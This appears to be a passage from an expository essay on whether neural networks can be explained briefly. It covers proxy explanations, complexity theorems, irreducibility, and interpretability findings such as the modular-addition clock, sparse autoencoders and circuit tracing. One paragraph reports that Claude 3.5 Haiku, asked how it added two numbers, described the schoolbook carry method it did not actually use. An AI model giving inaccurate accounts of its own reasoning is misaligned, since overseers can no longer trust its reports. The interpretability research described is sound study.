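A majority vote over five of the lender's nine conditions fails the matching rule because it sometimes disagrees with the lender. Whether it passes the elimination rule depends on the applicant. Someone who meets all nine conditions could fail any or all of the four that the proxy ignores and still get the loan. Another applicant might meet three of the proxy's five conditions and two of the other four. The lender and the proxy both approve, but the lender would refuse if the applicant failed either of those two. So the proxy gives the right answer but leaves out part of the reason. Sullivan says developers would have to check the elimination rule separately for each decision, and in 2024 she knew of no experiment that did so.

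Passing this test doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either. For the applicant who meets all nine conditions, any five of them are enough for approval, so 126 different sets of five would pass.

Sullivan's last step is to check what users take from the explanation. She concludes that LIME, a related method called SHAP, and methods that look for small changes that would reverse a decision are all at risk of failing at some step. As one remedy, she suggests using several imperfect proxies together, as chemists do with two incompatible models of chemical bonds. But this would require a rule for weighing proxies that conflict, and Sullivan cites evidence that several explanations at once can confuse people. She thinks the approach may suit engineers auditing a model more than it suits ordinary users.

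### Who knows where a proxy is wrong

The main objection to the comparison with science is that a refused applicant who reads a proxy's output typically doesn't know which parts are false or when they start to matter. Sullivan says the gas law succeeds mainly because its users usually know enough physics to see where its idealisations lie. Chemists can even calculate the error, as with the half-litre container.

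Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) made an early version of this objection in *Explaining Explanations in AI*. They argue that people can trust an approximation only if they know where it is reliable, where it fails and where its behaviour is uncertain. Engineers know this about Newton's physics, so the designers of GPS satellites correct for general relativity. Mittelstadt and his colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher Mary Hesse, who sorted a model's properties into those that match the real system, those that don't, and those nobody is sure about. Chemists have put most properties of the ideal gas into one of the first two groups, but someone who has just received a proxy is still unsure about nearly all of its properties.

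Fleisher replies that scientists are often in the same position. They can understand subatomic particles or the evolution of bats only through models, which they trust because the models predict well and have other virtues. The history of the gas law gives him some support. Robert Boyle published the relation between pressure and volume in the 1660s, about two centuries before van der Waals explained how real gases depart from it. Before then, people found its limits by experiment.

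Developers can experiment on a network much faster, and Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, points out that they have ways to check whether the features a proxy highlights affect the network's output. This is a good answer for developers, but applicants can't run such tests on the bank's network, so they depend on someone else to find the proxy's limits and describe them clearly. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) therefore accepts simplified explanations, provided users stay aware of where those explanations depart from the truth.

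More recent work tries to make those limits explicit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats an explanation as a proxy used to answer a chosen set of questions about what would happen if something changed. Researchers have to specify the questions, the kinds of proxy they will consider and how they will measure error. They should also check whether the questions can distinguish one proxy from another. For the applicant who meets all nine conditions, the lender's rule and "approve everyone" differ only on questions about changing five or more answers. The zeros would be much less misleading if the applicant knew that the explanation covered only smaller changes.

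*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) instead relies on constructive empiricism, the view that a scientific theory need only fit everything people have observed. A proxy must reproduce all of the network's recorded outputs, but its makers don't claim that it will match the network on other inputs or that it shows the network's real reasoning. This avoids overclaiming, but fitting the record is not enough for understanding. A list of the bank's past decisions would meet the requirement and, like the table of handshakes, would not help with the next case. The ideal gas law, taken as a theory of all gases, would fail the requirement because it conflicts with measurements at high pressure.

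Doctors may not need a true account of a network's reasoning. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) defends explanations by proxy against the criticism that they only approximate how a system reaches its answers. A proxy could help a doctor anticipate when a system will raise an alarm, even if it shows nothing about the steps inside. Philosophers call this functional understanding, which means knowing what something does without knowing how. The doctor would still need to know which patients the proxy is unreliable for.

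Scientists who use networks to learn about nature usually want more than that, and Oh and Jin argue that a proxy alone cannot provide it. They distinguish explanations of how something *could* work from explanations of how it *does* work. A faithful account of an accurate network can suggest the first kind, but even then it needs support from existing theory, similar systems that scientists already understand, or experiments. For example, a perfectly faithful proxy for one of the pneumonia models could show that asthma lowers a patient's predicted risk of death, but doctors would have to supply the reason, which is early intensive care.

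## How much a short explanation must get wrong

People who rely on a proxy need to know how often it is wrong. Sceptics expect any short description of a large network to be wrong often, while defenders of simple models think a short one usually loses little accuracy. For some functions, mathematicians can calculate the smallest possible error for a description of a given length, before anyone builds a proxy.

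### Functions with no short summary

Suppose the imaginary lender asks 20 yes/no questions instead of nine. Applicants can answer in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways, and a policy marks each combination "approve" or "refuse", so there are 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ possible policies. There are only 2ᵇ different texts of b bits (zeros and ones), so most policies have no exact description much shorter than the 1,048,576 bits needed to list every decision.

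Allowing mistakes helps less than one might expect. A proxy that may be wrong about 10 per cent of the combinations can stand in for every policy that differs from it on at most 104,857 rows. There are roughly 2⁴⁹²⁰⁰⁰ of these. But covering most of the 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ policies still takes about 2⁵⁵⁷⁰⁰⁰ proxies, and telling that many proxies apart takes about 557,000 bits. In general, matching a typical function of n yes/no inputs with an error rate of e takes about

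2ⁿ × (1 − H(e)) bits, where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

| Agreement with a typical 20-question policy | Length of description needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1,049,000 bits |
| 99% | 964,000 bits |
| 90% | 557,000 bits |
| 75% | 198,000 bits |
| 55% | 7,600 bits |
| 50% | almost none |

A one-kilobyte paragraph, or 8,000 bits, would be right only slightly more often than a coin toss. Even an explanation that is right 90 per cent of the time would be too long for anyone to memorise. Suzuki and Wang (2026) note in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* that the record for reciting pi is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits.

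Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, states a stronger result, that a description of a random function is wrong at least a quarter of the time unless it is almost as long as the full table. This is too strong, because a description that lists the answers for 60 per cent of the combinations and gives "approve" for the rest is wrong only about 20 per cent of the time. Rao's method proves the claim for descriptions of up to about 18 per cent of the table's length, or 189,000 bits here, close to the true limit of 198,000.

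### Why learned functions are far from random

Nobody could learn a random policy from examples, because knowing the lender's decisions on half of the combinations would not help predict the other half. A network that predicts new cases well has therefore learned a pattern that a random function would not contain.

A network's size also limits how complicated its function can be. Rao points out that a program can store a network by listing its weights and how they connect. A network with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each takes about 16,000 bits, so networks of that design can carry out at most 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ policies. The contrast is greater for larger inputs. A black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels can take 2⁷⁸⁴ forms, or about 10²³⁶, and a typical yes/no function of such pictures would need a description of about that many bits. No computer could store one, so every image network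 that people run computes one of the rare functions with a much shorter description.

A function can be far from random and still need a description much too long for a person to read. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a model with a billion weights, small by the standards of 2026, takes up 16 billion bits. A person reading day and night at a normal speed would read about 4 billion bits a year. The counting argument does not show whether a real network's function can be described in one line, needs all 16 billion bits, or falls somewhere in between.

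### Kolmogorov complexity and one guaranteed mistake

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A one-line program can print "01" a million times, even though the resulting text is two million characters long. The complexity of a decision function is the length of the shortest program that gives the right output for every input. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, because a program can include a translator between the languages.

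An exact explanation that a computer could apply cannot be much shorter than the shortest program that reproduces the model's behavior. But a short program may be no use to a reader. The rules of Go, AlphaGo Zero's training code and the starting value for its random numbers would completely describe the trained network, since running the code again would in principle rebuild every weight. That description is far shorter than the weights, but nobody could tell from reading it what moves the network will play.

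Rao's "complexity gap" theorem is that a proxy with clearly lower Kolmogorov complexity than the original model must differ from it on at least one input. Otherwise the two would be the same function, so the proxy's short program would also compute the model, and the model's complexity could not be higher.

The theorem is correct, but it guarantees only that a short explanation makes at least one mistake. Suppose a lender approves everyone except applicants with one of 1,000 combinations of answers, chosen at random from the 1,048,576 possible combinations. An exact description has to identify the exceptions, which takes about 11,500 bits. "Approve everyone" takes two words and is right about 99.9 per cent of the combinations. If the exceptions matter most, as Hendrycks and Hiscott fear, that low error rate is not very reassuring.

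Rao argues that any simpler proxy must have some error on average, but this fails if the inputs it gets wrong never occur. If no real applicant gives one of the 1,000 exceptional combinations of answers, the rule "approve everyone" makes no mistakes in practice. Rao also concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can read and negligible error. The complexity gap alone does not support this, because one mistake in a million inputs may well be negligible. The conclusion holds if "unrestricted" includes systems that behave like random functions.

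For functions with numerical inputs, Rao gives a useful upper limit on the length of an approximate description. Suppose each input lies between 0 and 1, and the output changes by at most 1 for each unit of distance. A table can divide the inputs into small cells and give one output for each. To keep every error below 0.1, it needs 64 cells for two inputs and about a trillion for ten. Some smooth functions need descriptions that grow this fast, but others don't. A function that always returns the same number is smooth and takes one line to describe, so Rao's claim of a similar lower limit for all smooth functions cannot be right.

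### Performance and the length of an exact explanation

Suzuki and Wang relate the length of an explanation to how well the model performs. Language models and image generators choose their outputs partly at random, so an exact explanation has to give the probability Q(y|x) that the model responds to input x with output y. Suzuki and Wang prove that

−log Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c,

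and that the same holds for averages over many inputs. The terms are:

- −log Q(y|x) is the log-perplexity, which is low when the model gives the desired output a high probability. In bits, it is 1 for a probability of one half and about 10 for one in a thousand.
- |e| is the number of characters in an explanation of what the model does with x. A fixed program must be able to calculate the model's probabilities from it to any precision.
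- L is the largest number of bits that a character takes up, such as 7 for plain English text.
- C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces the desired output from the input. Its average measures how complex the task is.
- c is a fixed number that does not depend on the model or the task.

So log-perplexity plus the length of an exact explanation is at least roughly the complexity of the task. The proof turns the explanation into a program:

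1. Given x, a computer uses the explanation to calculate the probability of every possible output.
2. A standard code then gives likely outputs short labels and unlikely ones long labels, so the label for y takes about −log Q(y|x) bits.
3. The explanation and the label together are enough to produce y. The logarithmic term in the inequality covers the cost of marking where the explanation ends.
4. No program that produces y from x is shorter than C(y|x), so the explanation and label can't be much shorter either.

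For example, suppose a model reliably prints a directory of a million random seven-digit telephone numbers on request. An exact explanation of the model has to contain those numbers, which take about 23 million bits, or about 3.3 million characters. This supports the sceptics' view that a model can't be much simpler than the separate facts it has learned.

Now suppose users ask the same model for one number at a time. Each answer takes only about 23 bits, so an explanation of a few characters would satisfy the inequality. A complete account of the model must still contain the whole directory, but the inequality doesn't show this because it applies to one answer at a time. The shortest program for an answer is never much longer than the answer itself, so neither is the explanation the inequality requires. It requires at most about 300 words for a chatbot answer of that length, and sets no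 minimum for a lending model that answers yes or no.

Nobody can calculate the complexity of a realistic task either. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that writing text is complex, and their evidence is that no program wrote well before large language models. Hinton's remark about pedestrians relied on the same kind of evidence.

Their result covers only explanations with no errors, and they also prove that allowing small errors can make an explanation much shorter. They start with simple probabilities for all possible outputs. They then choose one output that has no short description and make it very slightly more likely, at the expense of another. An exact description of the new probabilities must be long, because a program could use it to find the chosen output. But the old probabilities still have a short description, and they predict almost as well. The difference in length can be made arbitrarily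 large while the difference in performance is kept arbitrarily small.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, and that regulators should assume explanations are always incomplete. This is sensible advice for complex models, but it needs other support when their outputs are short.

### Approximating a disc with straight lines

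Neither theorem says how quickly the error falls as an explanation gets longer. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, study this for decision trees. They start with any yes/no function, such as a network's decision function, and a set of simple tests that the trees may use. They prove that exactly one of the following is true:

- On some data, every tree built from these tests has an error above a certain level, however deep it is.
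- Trees can get as close to the function as anyone likes on any data, but no formula based on the permitted error alone can say how deep they need to be.
- One fixed depth is enough for every permitted error above zero and for all data.

The paper's example is a ball, which in two dimensions is a disc. The function outputs yes for points within distance 1 of the centre. Suppose a decision tree's tests can measure only how far left or right a point is. The tree must then give the same answer for the centre and a point two units above it, though only the centre is in the disc. If each of these points makes up half the data, every such tree is wrong half the time.

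A tree whose tests can use straight lines at any angle can approximate the disc with a polygon. But the number of sides the polygon needs grows without limit as the data get closer to the edge of the disc.

If no data lie between distance 1 and distance 1 + μ from the centre, a polygon whose boundary fits into this margin makes no mistakes. A regular polygon with m sides drawn tightly around the disc has its corners at distance 1/cos(π/m), so eight sides are enough for a margin of 0.1, 23 for 0.01 and 71 for 0.001. The equivalent for a bank would be a clear gap between the applicants it approves and those it refuses, which few lenders could promise.

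When the tests are as simple as straight lines and the limit on depth has to hold for all data, the theorem shows that no function needs trees that get gradually deeper as the permitted error shrinks. The proof has two cases. If trees of some depth d beat a coin toss by a small margin on every possible set of data, then by a theorem from game theory, a weighted vote of such trees is right about every point in any finite sample. A fixed number of trees, r, is enough to reproduce the vote, and a single tree of depth r × d can run them one after another. If no depth is enough to beat a coin toss on every set of data, Bressan and colleagues mix the hardest cases into one distribution of data, on which any proposed limit on depth fails. For richer sets of tests, they prove only that the depth grows no faster than the logarithm of 1 divided by the permitted error.

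A fixed depth can still be large. Every policy based on 20 yes/no questions, even a random one, has a fixed depth, because a tree that splits on all 20 questions reproduces it exactly, but that tree may have a million leaves. The theorem also covers all possible data, whereas a bank has one population of applicants. Even if no depth works for all data, a shallow tree might describe the bank's own decisions well.

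### Computations without shortcuts

AlphaGo Zero's training code is a short description, but using it takes an enormous amount of calculation. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram argues that this is normal for trained systems. He calls a process *computationally irreducible* if the only way to find its result is to go through essentially all of its steps. By contrast, astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in its orbit in a million years without following it day by day.

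Wolfram experimented with systems much simpler than ordinary networks. In one experiment, each row of a grid of cells determined the next, and every cell used one of two rules. The goal was a pattern that died out after exactly 50 steps. A program changed the rule at one random place at a time and kept the change unless it made the result worse. The program reached the goal repeatedly, with a different arrangement of rules each time, and most of the arrangements looked complicated. A person can reach the same goal by putting the second rule in a single well-chosen place, but the program normally missed this solution.

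A trained system may do a job in a complicated way even when a simple way exists. This fits Rudin's advice to look for a simple model instead of explaining a complex one. Wolfram concludes that people cannot expect a "global human-level explanation" of what a trained system does. He compares training to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around. The wall's pattern has no deeper explanation than the shapes of those stones.

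The evidence for irreducibility here is mostly that the patterns look complicated and show no obvious mechanism, which does not prove there is no shortcut. Biederman saw no simple difference between the chicks until an expert pointed it out. Wolfram himself says that irreducible systems always contain "pockets of computational reducibility", where simpler laws hold, as they do for gases. He doubts only whether the pockets in trained networks will concern anything people want to know.

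Park (2022), in *The limited upside of interpretability*, applies the idea to future AI systems that act in complicated surroundings. Park argues that the most efficient way to predict such a system is to run it in exactly those surroundings, and that studying its internal workings in detail offers no shortcut. Coarse-grained models may still give reliable predictions, but only about a few things. Ecologists can estimate the mix of species in a forest, for example, but can't predict which tree will fill a particular gap.

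A reader named Erik replied with the example of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess. Nobody can predict its moves without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Similarly, in the game with 1,000 counters, a player who goes second and always leaves a multiple of four is certain to win, but nobody can list that player's moves in advance because they depend on what the opponent does. The result is easier to predict than the moves because many different games end the same way.

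Another reader, Beth, objected that Park's argument proves too much, since people predict one another quite well from their goals and habits. Park agreed, and said the main doubt was whether researchers could identify a system's intentions from its internal data. A further objection was that predictability is a matter of degree, and calling some systems irreducible treats it as a yes-or-no question.

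These replies work well for someone who wants to know where a system's behaviour will lead. They help a refused applicant less, because the applicant is asking about a single decision.

### Finding a short rule

Even if a short rule exists, people may not be able to find it. No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every object, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it. We can prove that a function has a short description by producing one, but there is no general way to prove that a function has none. A long, unsuccessful search for a simple account of a network is therefore evidence, but not proof, that no such account exists.

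Local explanations can also be hard to find. A *sufficient reason* is a set of inputs whose values guarantee the decision, whatever the other inputs are. For an applicant who meets all nine of the original lender's conditions, any five form a sufficient reason. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reports that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for a decision tree. This means nobody knows a method that stays reasonably fast in every case as the number of inputs grows, and most computer scientists think there is none. With 100 inputs, there are about 10³⁰ sets to consider. The problem is probably harder still for neural networks. Finding the smallest change that would reverse a decision is fast for a tree but NP-hard for a network.

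Surprisingly, some global explanations are easier to find than local ones. Bassan and colleagues also study sets of inputs that preserve a decision with a chosen probability instead of guaranteeing it. For a single case, holding another input fixed can lower this probability. If all combinations of answers are equally likely, an applicant has a 50 per cent chance of approval when nothing is known about them, but only a 36 per cent chance once we know they fail one condition. So for someone who meets exactly five conditions and gets the loan, holding one of the failed conditions fixed makes the explanation worse.

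Averaged over all applicants, however, fixing another input never lowers the probability. A program can therefore start with all the inputs and drop them one at a time, as long as the average stays above the chosen level. This quickly produces a set from which no other input can be dropped, though not always the smallest possible set. The method works even for neural networks if researchers calculate the probabilities on a fixed set of data. But it only lists the inputs that matter, and doesn't show how the network combines them.

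Some questions are hard to answer even about models that people can read. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) studies additive models such as Rudin's points scores. For such models, checking whether an input ever affects the decision is hard in general, even when every input is a yes or a no. Suppose a score has 40 yes-or-no items, most of them worth millions of points and one worth a single point. The one-point item affects a decision only if some combination of the other 39 falls exactly one point short of the threshold, and there are about 550 billion combinations.

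These results concern the worst cases as models grow. A computer can check every set of nine conditions instantly, and CORELS quickly found the best short rule list for the Florida records. But for networks with thousands of inputs, researchers usually have to accept an explanation without proof that it is the shortest.

### Exact explanations and rough ones

The theorems based on Kolmogorov complexity limit exact explanations, so they matter to anyone who wants a short text that specifies what a model will do with every possible input. A regulator may need less, such as proof that a lender never refuses an applicant who meets all nine conditions. One true sentence can state that guarantee, even if the rest of the lender's policy has no short description.

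The counting argument severely limits rough explanations, but only for functions with very little pattern. Bressan and colleagues' theorem also limits them when the permitted tests are unsuitable, as in the disc example, where tests could only distinguish left from right. Allowing better tests can remove that limit, just as allowing a rule to use counting shortened the lender's policy.

These results don't show whether a short rule can describe a real network's ordinary decisions without getting many of them wrong. The answer depends on how much structure researchers can find in the networks themselves.

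## Whether trained networks have a usable middle level of description

Forecasters can ignore individual molecules because a few large-scale quantities, such as pressure and temperature, largely determine what the air does next. The argument from weather prediction applies to a particular trained network only if the network also has such quantities, at a level between its billions of weights and its final answer.

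Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the middle level using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for machines that process information. The top level is the task the machine performs. The bottom level is the detail of how it runs, which for a network means multiplying inputs by weights. The middle level is the algorithm, meaning the quantities the machine tracks and the steps that turn them into an answer. The imaginary lender's task is to approve applicants who meet at least five of nine conditions. The bottom level of its network is a list of weights, and the algorithm is to count the conditions met and compare the count with a threshold. Researchers can already read every weight and test how well a network performs its task, so the dispute is about the algorithm.

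In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) propose scoring a description of a network by adding the length of the explanation to the length of the corrections needed to recover the network's exact behaviour. For the lender with 1,000 random exceptions, "approve everyone" is a very short explanation that needs a long list of corrections. Gauderis and colleagues therefore set a limit on the error first, then look for the shortest explanation within it. The explanation must also describe each part of the network well enough for someone to rebuild that part, so a proxy that matches only the final outputs would fail. They say existing methods only approximate this standard.

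### Gas atoms forget, brain cells do not

Lillicrap and Kording think the physics of gases is a poor model for explaining the brain's complicated abilities. Neuroscientists who hope for a compact account of the brain often cite it because temperature and pressure replace the states of countless atoms. But gas atoms are identical and interchangeable, and their past affects them only briefly, whereas each brain cell may be unique and is effectively shaped by its history back to the animal's birth.

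A few collisions erase almost every trace of where a gas atom has been, so two containers of gas with the same temperature and pressure behave alike, whatever happened to them last week. If each atom's history affected how it moved next, these averages would leave out information that physicists need for prediction.

Lillicrap and Kording's point about brain cells applies in part to artificial networks. The neurons of an image network keep no trace of the previous picture, so their activity has an even shorter memory than a gas. The weights, however, hold the results of all of training.

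Their other objection, the one about balloons, is that a compact model cannot hold all the separate facts a network has learned. This rules out a short description that can replace the network, but not a short description of how the network stores and uses its facts. Similarly, a library's shelving rules can fit on a card even though its books cannot. Lillicrap and Kording suggest dividing theories of the brain into compact principles and incompressible data, but they expect to find the principles in how the brain develops and learns.

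### Explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the opposite hope the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligent system, provided the system belongs to a certain class of complexity. The weak form is that they can understand most of it. The principle would be false if networks relied on many "alien concepts" that nobody can translate into human terms.

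The principle's proponents call it a conjecture and offer no arguments that it is true. They argue only that mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithms inside networks, cannot succeed without at least the weak form. That gives researchers a reason to test the principle, but it isn't evidence for it. The principle is also hard to test as it stands, because the class of complexity has not been defined yet.

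Even the strong form would not imply a short rule, because it assumes people have plenty of time, good explanations, memory aids and other tools. Engineers can understand a million-line program one piece at a time, though none could recite it. The principle could therefore hold for a bank's lending network without giving a refused applicant a reason they could follow.

### A network that adds on a clock

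The best evidence that a network can have a middle level comes from very small ones. In the early 2020s several groups studied networks that learn modular addition, in which the count starts again after a fixed number, as it does on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock, for example, is two o'clock. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues recovered the full method of one such network, which added numbers on a clock with 113 hours. It was a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, but had only one layer. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums, and it learned to answer the rest.

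The network adds two numbers, a and b, as follows:

1. It represents each number as the position of a hand on a dial, stored as the cosine and sine of the angle 2πka/113. The whole number k sets how far the hand turns for each step from one number to the next. The network uses five dials, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. On each dial it combines the two positions into the position for a + b, using the school formulas cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. A hand that passes the top simply carries on, so the network never has to subtract 113.
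3. For every possible answer c, it calculates the cosine of the angle between the hand for a + b and the hand for c. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and less otherwise.
4. It adds up the results from the five dials and chooses the answer with the highest total.

One dial would be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny, because on any single dial some wrong answer scores 0.998 and the right one scores 1. If the five dials count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the numbers on either side of it score about −2.

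Nanda and colleagues found that a weighted sum of these cosines accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing any of the five frequencies harmed the network's performance, while removing other frequencies did not. A half-page description thus matches the intermediate steps of a network with more than 200,000 weights.

A much shorter rule, "add the numbers and take the remainder", gives the same answers. It has perfect fidelity but lacks process match, since the network never calculates a remainder. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that another team found a second method in some networks trained on the same task. Researchers call the first method the Clock and the second the Pizza, which works from the midpoint between the two hands' tips. Correct answers alone could not have shown which of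 the two methods a network used.

This was a favourable case because the task has an exact mathematical structure that the researchers already knew, and the network had nothing else to learn.

### Turning small networks into programs

Working out one network by hand takes a long time, so Eric Michaud and colleagues tried to automate this in 2024. Their system, MIPS, starts from small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a few numbers forward as a memory. It simplifies the network and tries to convert its memory into whole numbers. It then searches for a short formula that gives the next memory and the output, and writes the result as a Python program. For a network that adds binary numbers digit by digit, the program needs to store only whether to carry a one.

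MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. The language model GPT-4, which wrote programs without looking inside any network, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 did not.

The networks were tiny and the algorithmic tasks were ones programmers routinely solve in a few lines, yet the automatic search failed on almost half of them. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a network has no short description. The 32 successes are also limited evidence about large networks, because nobody knows whether a chatbot's memory consists of anything as simple as whole numbers.

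### Features, neurons and the error that remains

In larger networks, researchers first have to decide what the parts are. Single neurons seemed a poor choice because many responded to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was "superposition", the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts.

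Sparse autoencoders, the method that found a cyclone pattern in GraphCast, are meant to undo this mixing. A second network rewrites the activity of the first as a combination of "features", patterns chosen from a very large set, and then rebuilds the original activity from them. Its training minimises

error in the rebuilt activity + λ × a penalty for using many features.

As in Rudin's formula for rule lists, λ determines how much weight simplicity gets relative to accuracy. When λ is high, only a few features are active at once and people can examine them, but the rebuilt activity is less accurate.

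The reconstruction error can be large. In 2024 OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's internal activity. When its researchers replaced that activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features therefore missed much of what GPT-4 had gained from the other nine-tenths, and there were still far too many for a person to read.

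Some researchers now doubt that the mixing was ever as bad as it seemed. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread its early evidence. Much of that evidence came from an image network whose last layer had almost no easily interpretable neurons. Ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, raised the share to 99 to 100 per cent. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and each direction is called a "pole". In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

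Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. If the percentages are right, researchers can study networks directly and avoid the errors that a second network adds. But a list of neurons' jobs is more like a dictionary than a rule. Qwen3-32B has more than a million neurons, so describing each in ten words would take more than ten million words.

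In the forum reply *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) accepts much of Goodfire's evidence, including a finding that removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activity in one kind of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. The author also notes that people originally wanted to look inside networks to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. In such situations, neurons that are easy to label on ordinary text may behave differently, and the 8 per cent of activity that researchers keep for ordinary text may not be what matters.

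### Tracing one answer at a time

Features are only the parts of an algorithm. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) look for the steps by building a "replacement model", a proxy in which features replace the original neurons. They trained several, and the largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, has 30 million features.

They measured fidelity on a smaller language model with 18 layers. To exclude words that were too easy, they used text where the model predicted the next word correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. The best replacement gave the same most likely word as the model 50 per cent of the time. That is far better than chance, given the number of possible words, but a proxy that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor guide to it.

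For a single prompt, the researchers therefore add "error nodes", which supply whatever the features missed. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine the earlier words it draws on at each step. The outputs then match exactly, but only because the researchers have patched in the difference, and nobody can interpret the patches. Ameisen and colleagues warn that the two models may still use different mechanisms.

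Researchers then draw a graph in which each active feature is a point and each influence of one feature on another is a line. A short prompt can produce millions of lines. Removing the least important parts typically cuts the number of points by a factor of ten, but the graph then explains 20 per cent less of the behaviour. Hundreds of points and tens of thousands of lines often remain, and researchers sort these into groups and label them by hand.

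In one of the clearest results, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly adds "Austin" to an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to favour "Austin". To check this, they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". "Texas" is therefore a real intermediate quantity that researchers can change with predictable results. The two-step account is true but incomplete, because the graph of interactions between features also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

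Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases they explained only a small fraction of the mechanism, and the published examples are the successes. Such a method can still establish that intermediate steps exist, but it would not be much use to a regulator who needs to know how a model will handle the next prompt. Their most consistent finding was "massive complexity", even in simple contexts, and they think only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe the model faithfully.

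### How a language model adds 36 and 59

The same method shows that a commercial model's arithmetic is far from the tidy clock. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. On the first, which is rough, features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" lead to a feature for a total near 92. On the second, which is exact but covers only the last digit, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 lead to a feature for a total ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92, so the rough path can be off by almost 5 without causing a mistake.

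When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1. It learned in training to write explanations like people's, which is a separate skill from doing the sum. Asking a model for its algorithm is therefore not a reliable way to get a description that matches its actual process.

Nikankin and colleagues had reached a similar view of other language models, which they said do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons respond to different patterns in the numbers, such as a range or a last digit, and each raises the scores of the answers that fit. The right answer scores highest because it fits many of these partial rules. Kantamneni and Tegmark, however, found that some language models use a version of the clock, with numbers arranged along a spiral. Both findings can be right, since Lindsey and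 colleagues saw several mechanisms working in parallel on almost every prompt.

Some parts of a bag of heuristics are surprisingly general, so finding one isn't a clear victory for the sceptics. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in lists of academic references. One citation was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model predicted the volume's year, 1995, by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding a 9 and a 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. A short description of one feature thus helped predict the model's behaviour in a setting that has little to do with sums.

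The rule "estimate the total, work out the last digit and pick the number that fits both" is short and describes this part of the model fairly faithfully. But it covers only what happens once the model has started to add. Lindsey and colleagues could not say exactly how the model recognises that a journal citation, a table of costs or a list of astronomical observations requires addition.

### Starting from the concept

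Hendrycks and other researchers developed a different approach in 2023, which they called representation engineering. It starts with a concept that people already care about, such as honesty:

1. Researchers write pairs of prompts that differ in the concept, for example by telling the model to answer honestly or dishonestly.
2. They record the activity of many neurons for each prompt and find the direction in which the two sets of recordings differ most consistently.
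3. To measure the concept in a new case, they check how far the model's activity lies in that direction. To change the model's behaviour, they add or subtract some of the direction as it runs.

This direction is perhaps the closest equivalent to temperature in a large network, because it is a single quantity spread over many neurons that researchers can both read and adjust. They know much less about the laws that connect such quantities. Meteorologists can calculate wind from pressure, but no comparable formula gives a model's next action from its honesty score.

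The approach also finds only what researchers think to look for. They probably wouldn't have searched for a feature that means "add something near 57". Lindsey and colleagues started from the model's own parts for this reason, though they expect simpler top-down methods to remain useful alongside theirs.

More recent tools combine the two approaches. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, reads out the concepts that a model represents partway through its calculation. It estimates how small changes in the activity at one layer would affect the output, and averages the estimates over many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that sorts the activity into clusters and largely discards the clusters that give poor readings, which lets it find the intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably.

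### A record of disappointments

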